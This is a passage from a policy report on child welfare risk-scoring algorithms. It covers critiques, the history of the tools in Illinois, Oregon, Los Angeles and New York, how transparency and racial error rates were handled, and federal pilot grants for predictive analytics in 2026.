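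Two of the AFST's developers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, were among the researchers. Stapleton and colleagues object that the researchers asked workshop participants about particular design choices but never whether an agency should use a model at all. Stapleton and colleagues asked that question in their own workshops, and 19 of the 32 people who answered a survey disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, while five agreed. Twenty-six didn't trust child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did.

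That study, by contrast, leans against the models. The researchers recruited through their contacts and through an organisation of affected parents that trains advocates, so they probably heard from more critics than a random sample would include. They also conclude that agencies shouldn't use the models at all. Still, participants gave much the same survey answers before and after the workshops, so the workshops don't seem to have shaped their views, and about half of the participants had worked in child welfare or trained for it.

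The two teams differ more on the remedy than on how people feel about the tools. Brown and colleagues think agencies can earn trust by explaining the tools better. Stapleton's participants mostly asked for rules on how agencies may use data, regular checks for racial bias, and a say in the decisions, so better explanations alone would satisfy few of them.

Neither set of workshops provides much evidence about children's views. Stapleton and colleagues excluded anyone under 18, and their 35 participants included one former foster youth and one adoptee. An adult whose childhood referral an agency wrongly closed might judge a risk score very differently from a parent whom an agency wrongly investigated, but no study has sought out such adults.

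### Prediction or material help

Some critics think that even a fairer or more accurate score would be a mistake. Dorothy Roberts, a legal scholar, argues in her book *Torn Apart* (2022) that the "welfare" in "child welfare" is a euphemism for policing, and that child protection gives the state a pretext to watch poor Black families and punish them by separating them. *To Abolish Family Policing*, an interview with her in Parapraxis, links this argument to prison abolition. Roberts wants to abolish the system, so by her argument better predictions would only help it do the wrong thing more efficiently.

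Glaberson (2024) argues in *The Epistemic Injustice of Algorithmic Family Policing* that the child welfare system works partly by discrediting what its targets know and say, and that risk models which favour jail and police data continue this, according to the summary in Georgetown Law's *Data and Automation in Child Welfare*. For instance, the siblings' mother may have a good explanation for the gas bill, but the model has no input for it, though it has one for the father's month in jail.

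Some critics object to scoring families even when there is evidence that a tool has narrowed racial gaps. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* accepts that algorithms don't seem to have increased disparities for Black children, but argues that claims of fairness help to make a coercive system look legitimate. The dispute is over whether investigations do more good than harm, which an audit of the scores can't settle.

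The obvious reply to rejecting scores is that, until someone replaces the hotline, screeners still have to decide what to do about each report, and without a score they will decide some other way. Roberts's own work strengthens this reply. In a 2002 passage quoted in *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021), she blamed the system's harms partly on "vague definitions of neglect, unbridled discretion, and lack of training". Removing the score but keeping the hotline would restore some of that discretion. Supporters of the tools see too little information as the bigger danger. FREOPP (2026), an American think tank, describes agencies as "operating without a full picture".

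The critics' best answer is to change which calls come in. Workshop participants suggested a tool to tell teachers and other mandated reporters when not to call and where to send the family instead. Others wanted to give the money to families. A caseworker in California said a mother with one or a few children gets $300 to $400 a month in welfare, while a foster parent in her county gets at least $1,000. Money is most likely to help in cases of neglect, and paying the siblings' gas bill might do more for them than any decision about an investigation.

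Dropping the model wouldn't pay for much material help. Allegheny paid its developers over $1 million, or about $63 for each referral the county took in 2017. More money goes to foster care and investigations, so the argument for material help is about the whole system's budget. A county could provide that help and still keep a score, or use one to decide who gets help first. Several participants favoured using a score this way, as long as the help didn't bring more surveillance.

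People who know the child welfare system don't fall into clear camps on these questions. Four agency workers in one workshop agreed that abolishing the system would be best, while several parents who were very critical of it wanted a much smaller one instead. Two of those workers would still have kept the risk tools, and one parent wanted to reform the agencies but abolish the tools completely.

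## Why agencies adopted, changed or dropped these tools

Agencies have rarely adopted or dropped a risk model because of the kind of evidence described so far. Illinois cancelled one after it failed to flag children who died and state inspectors criticised the contract for it. Oregon withdrew a model that had an unusually careful correction for race, saying the score did not fit a new checklist. Los Angeles County abandoned one model and later extended another to all its offices. New York City has scored families since 2018 without telling them. In 2026 the federal government began paying states to build more of these tools.

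### Illinois: a score that looked like a probability

Rapid Safety Feedback began in Hillsborough County, Florida, where the non-profit Eckerd Connects ran child welfare services, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool*. Eckerd ran the Illinois version with a for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. This version gave each child named in a hotline allegation a score from 1 to 100 for their risk of death or serious harm over the next two years.

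In December 2017 Beverly Walker, director of the Illinois child welfare department, ended its $366,000 child abuse prediction programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017). The software gave 4,100 children a "90 percent" probability and failed to flag some who did die, according to Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not 'Predicting Much'*, which summarises Chicago Tribune reporting.

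Deaths are so rare that even a good model raises mostly false alarms about them. Suppose that 40 of 40,000 reported children will die or nearly die within two years. A model that catches 32 of the 40 and wrongly flags only 5 percent of the others raises about 2,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its warnings are right. A high rank on a scale of 1 to 100 can therefore mean a very low chance of death, and a caseworker who reads 90 as "90 percent" will greatly overestimate the risk. Allegheny's developers avoided this problem by predicting removal from the home instead.

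Eckerd Connects stood by its model and blamed errors in the data the state supplied. It also regretted wording that had suggested it could predict the probability of harm, according to the Associated Press' *Illinois child welfare to end use of predictive program*. Because the model was proprietary, outsiders couldn't test whether the data or the model was at fault. With the weights and corrected records, an independent team could have recalculated the scores and counted how many of the children who died would have been flagged, much as researchers did with Allegheny's faulty scores. *Illinois Department of Children and Family Services Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback* (Morisy, 2016) had requested documents about the software under the state's freedom of information law a year before the cancellation.

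Walker also had good reasons to end the programme whether or not the scores worked. The previous director, George Sheldon, had given associates from his time in Florida a series of deals without competitive bids, including the one with Eckerd. He left in June 2017, and a month later two inspectors general concluded that he and the department had mismanaged the Eckerd deal by classifying it as a grant. These details come from a Tribune article that a reader quoted on Capitol Fax's *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017).

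Her department then set out to change how it indexed and linked investigations, and considered seeking a law that would let it keep records of unproven allegations. This suggests that Eckerd had a point about the data. But keeping those records would also give more families a history that a later score could count against them.

### Oregon: equal errors, at a price

Oregon's Department of Human Services built its own tool, Safety at Screening, and published much more about it, including a 2019 technical report that listed its more than 180 inputs. Like the first AFST, it predicted two things: whether a child would be removed from home within two years if the agency investigated, and whether a new investigation would follow if it did not. It used only the agency's own records, with no jail, health or benefits data.

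Screeners saw a score from 1 to 4 for each prediction after entering the details of the call. The developers chose four levels because, with a finer scale, workers might set their own cut-offs for different kinds of family.

The state's past decisions gave it a reason to want such a tool. Staff had investigated 34 percent of the children with the lowest removal score, though only 1 percent of the children with that score were removed from home. They had closed the referrals of a third of the children with the highest score, and 40 percent of those children were later removed from home.

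The developers also used race as an input and set separate cut-offs for each racial group. They aimed for equalized odds, which they measured by comparing the false positive and false negative rates of every pair of groups and taking the smallest ratio, so 1 would mean identical error rates. The correction raised this ratio from 0.43 to 0.76 and lowered the removal model's accuracy from 81 to 79 percent. The table shows the error rates before and after the correction. The agency used two-letter codes for the groups, and the last code probably covers white and Asian children.

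| Group | Removals missed, before → after | Other children flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 36% → 29% | 15% → 21% |
| Hispanic | 29% → 27% | 19% → 21% |
| Native American | 24% → 30% | 34% → 27% |
| White or Asian | 34% → 30% | 16% → 20% |
| All children | 33% → 29% | 17% → 21% |

Most of the two-point loss in accuracy fell on families who would never face a removal. About 7 percent of the children were removed from home, so out of every 1,000 children, the corrected model would flag about 37 more who stayed at home and about 3 more who were removed.

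The correction also flagged a larger share of the Black children who stayed at home, because the original model had flagged few of them and had missed more removals of Black children than of any other group. Native American children benefited most from fewer false alarms. All these error rates treat removal as the true outcome, so if the state had removed children of one race too readily, the correction would have built that mistake into the cut-offs.

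Oregon started using the tool in December 2018 with 11 screeners. Over the next few months it merged its district hotlines into one, and about 70 percent of the new hotline's staff came from outside child welfare. Oregon DHS warned in its *Safety at Screening Research Brief* that it might be difficult to identify the effect of any one change. The agency never had a test that separated the scores' effect on decisions from the effects of the other changes.

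In May 2022 the department emailed staff that it would stop using the tool at the end of June. It said the purpose was to reduce disparities in investigations (Ho and Burke, 2022, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*). The announcement came weeks after Ho and Burke's Associated Press story on racial disparities in Allegheny's scores. It also followed questions from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who said he was glad the department was taking his concerns about racial bias seriously.

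In Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse Risk Algorithm* (2022), the department's spokesman, Jake Sunderland, denied any connection between the decision and the press coverage. He said the state had decided in 2021 to replace its screening process with the Structured Decision Making (SDM) checklist, and that the score could not be part of the new process because the checklist uses facts specific to each family.

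That explanation is hard to accept as it stands. The score also used facts about each family, such as its earlier reports, and a worker can look at both a score and a checklist. In one Los Angeles office, staff check a family's SDM risk level when they review referrals that a model has flagged. Oregon may reasonably have preferred one consistent procedure, but it had no technical need to choose between the two. The state replaced a tool that had public error rates by race with a checklist, and on the California evidence, an SDM form predicts later harm less well than a model does.

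### Los Angeles County: a second attempt

In 2014 Los Angeles County started testing its first risk model, AURA, from the software company SAS. SAS studied child deaths, near-deaths and other "critical incidents" from 2011 and 2012, according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Uncharted Waters*. Like the Illinois tool, AURA tried to predict very rare events. StateScoop's *Won't somebody think of the children* reports that the county dropped AURA after three years because it was returning thousands of false positives.

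The county's second model predicts removal from home, which happens to about 13 percent of the children investigated there within two years. University researchers, including Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan from the Allegheny team, built it, and the county published a list of all 292 inputs. Three offices began using it in August 2021. It played no part in the hotline's decision. If an investigation scored in the top tenth and involved a child aged ten or younger, the supervisor received an alert to oversee it more closely. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues wrote that they deliberately placed the model between formal decisions so that it would support staff without dictating their decisions.

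Their evaluation found that deaths and near-deaths after these high-risk investigations were 23 percent less frequent in the pilot offices than in other offices. In a September 2024 press release, *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*, Los Angeles County DCFS also reported no increase in racial disparities and said it would adopt the tool permanently. By June 2026 it had extended the tool to the last of its 19 regional offices.

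The 23 percent is encouraging, but the county did not choose the pilot offices at random, and the people who built the model took part in the analysis. The offices also started using the score at the same time as they gave the families it picked out more supervision and services. The extra supervision might have helped just as much if managers had chosen the families in some other way.

In July 2025 the county gave the model a new job that comes much closer to screening. Under "Enhanced Referral Review", three offices use low scores to look again at referrals that the hotline has just screened in. A team can then close the referral, with or without an offer of services, before anyone investigates. A referral qualifies only if:

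- its score is in the bottom half
- the hotline gave investigators five days to respond
- nobody alleges physical abuse, sexual abuse, severe neglect or a caretaker who is unable to cope
- the family has no open case and little history with the agency

Between July and December 2025, 378 of 2,005 investigations (19 percent) in the three offices qualified. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues do not report how many of these the teams closed. Staff in all three offices said the model sometimes flagged neglect referrals that clearly needed a visit, typically because the family had little history and so a low score. If the two hungry siblings lived in Los Angeles and their family were unknown to the agency, their referral could easily qualify, and the team's only reason not to close it would be the teacher's account.

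In an earlier review, county staff reread 40 low-scoring referrals about Black children that had led to no confirmed allegation and no services. They had expected to find unnecessary investigations, but concluded that the hotline had been right to screen these referrals in, because many of the families needed follow-up. Many of the calls concerned domestic violence. A low score and an investigation that confirms nothing are therefore weak evidence that a visit was unnecessary.

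The county previously used its model to supervise investigations and now uses it to undo decisions to investigate. Critics would call this function creep, although this time the change spares families an investigation. The county planned three months of monitoring from May 2026 before deciding whether to extend the reviews.

A model's accuracy is easy to misread, even for its developers. In a July 2026 summary, they wrote that the AUC of 0.83 means the model classified 83 percent of test cases correctly, but AUC measures how well a model ranks cases by risk. Their other figures imply that treating the highest-scoring tenth of cases as predicted removals would be right about 88 percent of the time, and flagging nobody would be right about 87 percent of the time.

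### New York City: families already under investigation

New York City's model is used after the hotline stage, so its history offers little evidence about screening. The city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) built it and has used it since May 2018. Ten days into an investigation, the model estimates the likelihood that ACS will confirm physical or sexual abuse of a child within the next 24 months, according to the city's *LL35* (2025), a yearly disclosure that city law requires. As in Allegheny, the family's score is that of its highest-scoring child. Staff use the scores to choose about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for a quality review.

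Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) reports that the model uses 279 variables and is based on cases from 2013 and 2014. The variables include the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and whether a parent suffered abuse as a child. The city now has six algorithms for child welfare.

An internal audit found that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases", but that the model was better at predicting which past cases ended in harm than the agency's earlier criteria, such as a child under one or a caretaker who used drugs. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) brought the audit to public attention. A spokesperson for ACS told The Markup that no predictive tool is free from bias, and that the agency uses current as well as past data to avoid relying on historical patterns. This answers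 the complaint only in part, because the weight the model gives to each current fact about a family still comes from older cases.

Parents have almost no way to find out about the score. Nila Natarajan, who defends parents in Brooklyn, said that nothing in the case files her office receives suggests the use of an algorithm, according to Brooklyn Defender Services' *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*. Vice reported that when the city's comptroller asked whether the public could complain about the model, ACS replied that "there would be no basis for a complaint" because the model only picks cases for staff to review. But a review can change what happens to a family, and the score can affect which families are reviewed.

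### How much the histories can show

| Tool | Built by | What outsiders can see | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois | Eckerd Connects and Mindshare | Very little | Dropped in December 2017 |
| Safety at Screening, Oregon | The agency | Inputs, and error rates by race | Dropped in June 2022 |
| Risk Stratification Model, Los Angeles | University researchers with the county | Inputs and accuracy | In use, with a new role |
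| Severe harm model, New York | The agency | Short yearly disclosures | In use |
| AFST, Allegheny County | University researchers | Inputs, and weights on request | In use |
| Douglas County's tool | Much the same researchers | Methods and accuracy | Unclear |

A tool's survival is weak evidence of how well it worked. Oregon published more about its tool's racial errors than any other agency in this report, and it withdrew the tool. New York tells families nothing about its algorithms and has expanded their use. Critics can more easily challenge tools they can examine, so these tools may be overrepresented among those abandoned.

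Changes of leadership matter too. Illinois had a new director who had no reason to defend her predecessor's contract. Oregon was about to hire its eighth child welfare director in six years, under a crisis oversight board that the governor had ordered. Budgets may also determine whether an agency keeps a tool, even when its press releases don't mention them. Neither state seems to have measured whether children or families did better after it dropped the scores.

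Allegheny changed its model several times in response to problems, for example by dropping the re-referral prediction and loosening the rule for low scores. According to the county's web page, the tool is still in use and the county now helps other agencies decide whether to adopt one. The published research on Douglas County's tool comes from its early days and does not show whether teams still open the score.

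### The press, the Justice Department and the law

Eubanks's book had brought the Allegheny tool to national attention by 2018, and an Associated Press story did so again in April 2022. The story drew on research by Stapleton and colleagues into what would have happened if the score had been used without screeners. The county called that research "hypothetical" because workers can always override the tool. Later stories covered the ACLU's audit and the use of disability data.

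The Justice Department inquiry that Ho and Burke reported in 2023 arose from concern that treatment records could raise the scores of parents with disabilities, whom federal law protects from discrimination by public agencies. NCCPR (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals, wrote in May that the department was "reportedly" still investigating. No finding, settlement or lawsuit seems to have been made public, and the county has kept the tool. A ruling could settle whether agencies, in Pittsburgh and elsewhere, may use treatment records at all. Oregon's design would have avoided the problem because it left such records out.

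Few laws deal with these tools specifically. New York City's disclosure law requires agencies to list their algorithms every year, but ACS can comply without publishing the weights or telling families that they have been scored. Connecticut and California each passed a law in 2023 that requires an inventory of automated systems in state agencies, and Connecticut's also requires assessments for discrimination. California's law does not cover the Los Angeles model because counties run child protection there. In Congress, Wyden has sponsored a bill for national oversight of automated systems. None of these measures gives parents the right to see or contest a score.

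### Federal money in 2026

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which funds state child welfare programmes, held a roundtable on these tools in December 2024, before the present administration took office, and published a brief about their potential in March 2025. President Trump's executive order "Fostering the Future for American Children and Families" then directed ACF to expand states' use of predictive analytics. On May 28, 2026, ACF offered $6 million for three-year pilots (ACF, *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, 2026).

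The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) wants one available foster home for every child in foster care. It expects the tools to help by steering low-risk families away from the system and by sooner identifying children who need a placement. In Illinois, the motive was instead fear of failing to predict a child's death. ACF's approach creates a technical problem because most of these models learn to predict removal. If a state removes fewer children, the old probabilities will be too high, and the state will have to retrain the model on data that reflect its changed decisions.

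*Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), limited applications to state, territorial and tribal agencies, which excluded counties such as Allegheny and Los Angeles. It lists hotline intake first among the uses that particularly interest ACF. The table compares the main grant terms with what they leave the agency to decide.

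| Subject | What ACF expects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Continuous checks, and a plan to recalibrate the model by re-examining its weights | How often, and whether to check each racial group |
| Thresholds | A method for setting them and for judging whether they suit the area | How many false alarms are acceptable |
| Overrides | Opportunities for staff to override the model | Whether staff must give reasons |
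| Families | A role for families and communities in design and oversight | Whether a parent may see or contest a score |
| Evaluation | Measures of activities and outcomes | Whether to use a comparison group |

ACF does not require an interpretable model or reasons for each score. Applicants had to describe their team's experience with "bias mitigation", "explainability" and other ethical matters, but the matching review criterion covers only transparency, accountability and the limits of the tools. An agency could therefore win a grant for a black-box model, as long as its staff could override it.

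The terms also forbid spending the grant on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including "DEI- or DEIA-related research" (the A stands for accessibility), a phrase ACF does not define. Read narrowly, the ban would allow checking whether a score means the same risk for Black and white children, because that is ordinary validation. The request for experience with bias mitigation supports this reading. Read broadly, the ban might cover a study like the Los Angeles review of referrals about Black children, or a test of how the scores treat disabled parents.

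The ban doesn't clearly prohibit bias tests, but it gives a cautious agency reason to avoid them or pay for them from other funds. ACF considered applicants' compliance with the ban when it chose the winners. A separate clause forbids activities that discriminate by race, and Oregon's race-specific cut-offs would probably violate it.

In August, ACF awarded roughly $600,000 each to 10 jurisdictions to test predictive analytics in child welfare. They are Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. ACF received 21 applications, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Some winners will use models to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or paperwork. Alex Adams, who leads ACF, said all the projects focus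 on "decision support, not decision making". Officials in Allegheny and New York say the same about their tools.

Nebraska seems to have learned from cases like Illinois. It plans to build and maintain its own models instead of relying on a vendor's proprietary system, and Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) lists transparency and accountability among the reasons. Oregon also built its own tool, which made it easier to inspect.

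The pilots were due to start on September 30, 2026, and run for three years. Other states don't have to wait for the results, because ACF will already pay half of certain costs for any state that invests in such a model. The grant's terms on monitoring, thresholds and overrides apply only to the ten winners.
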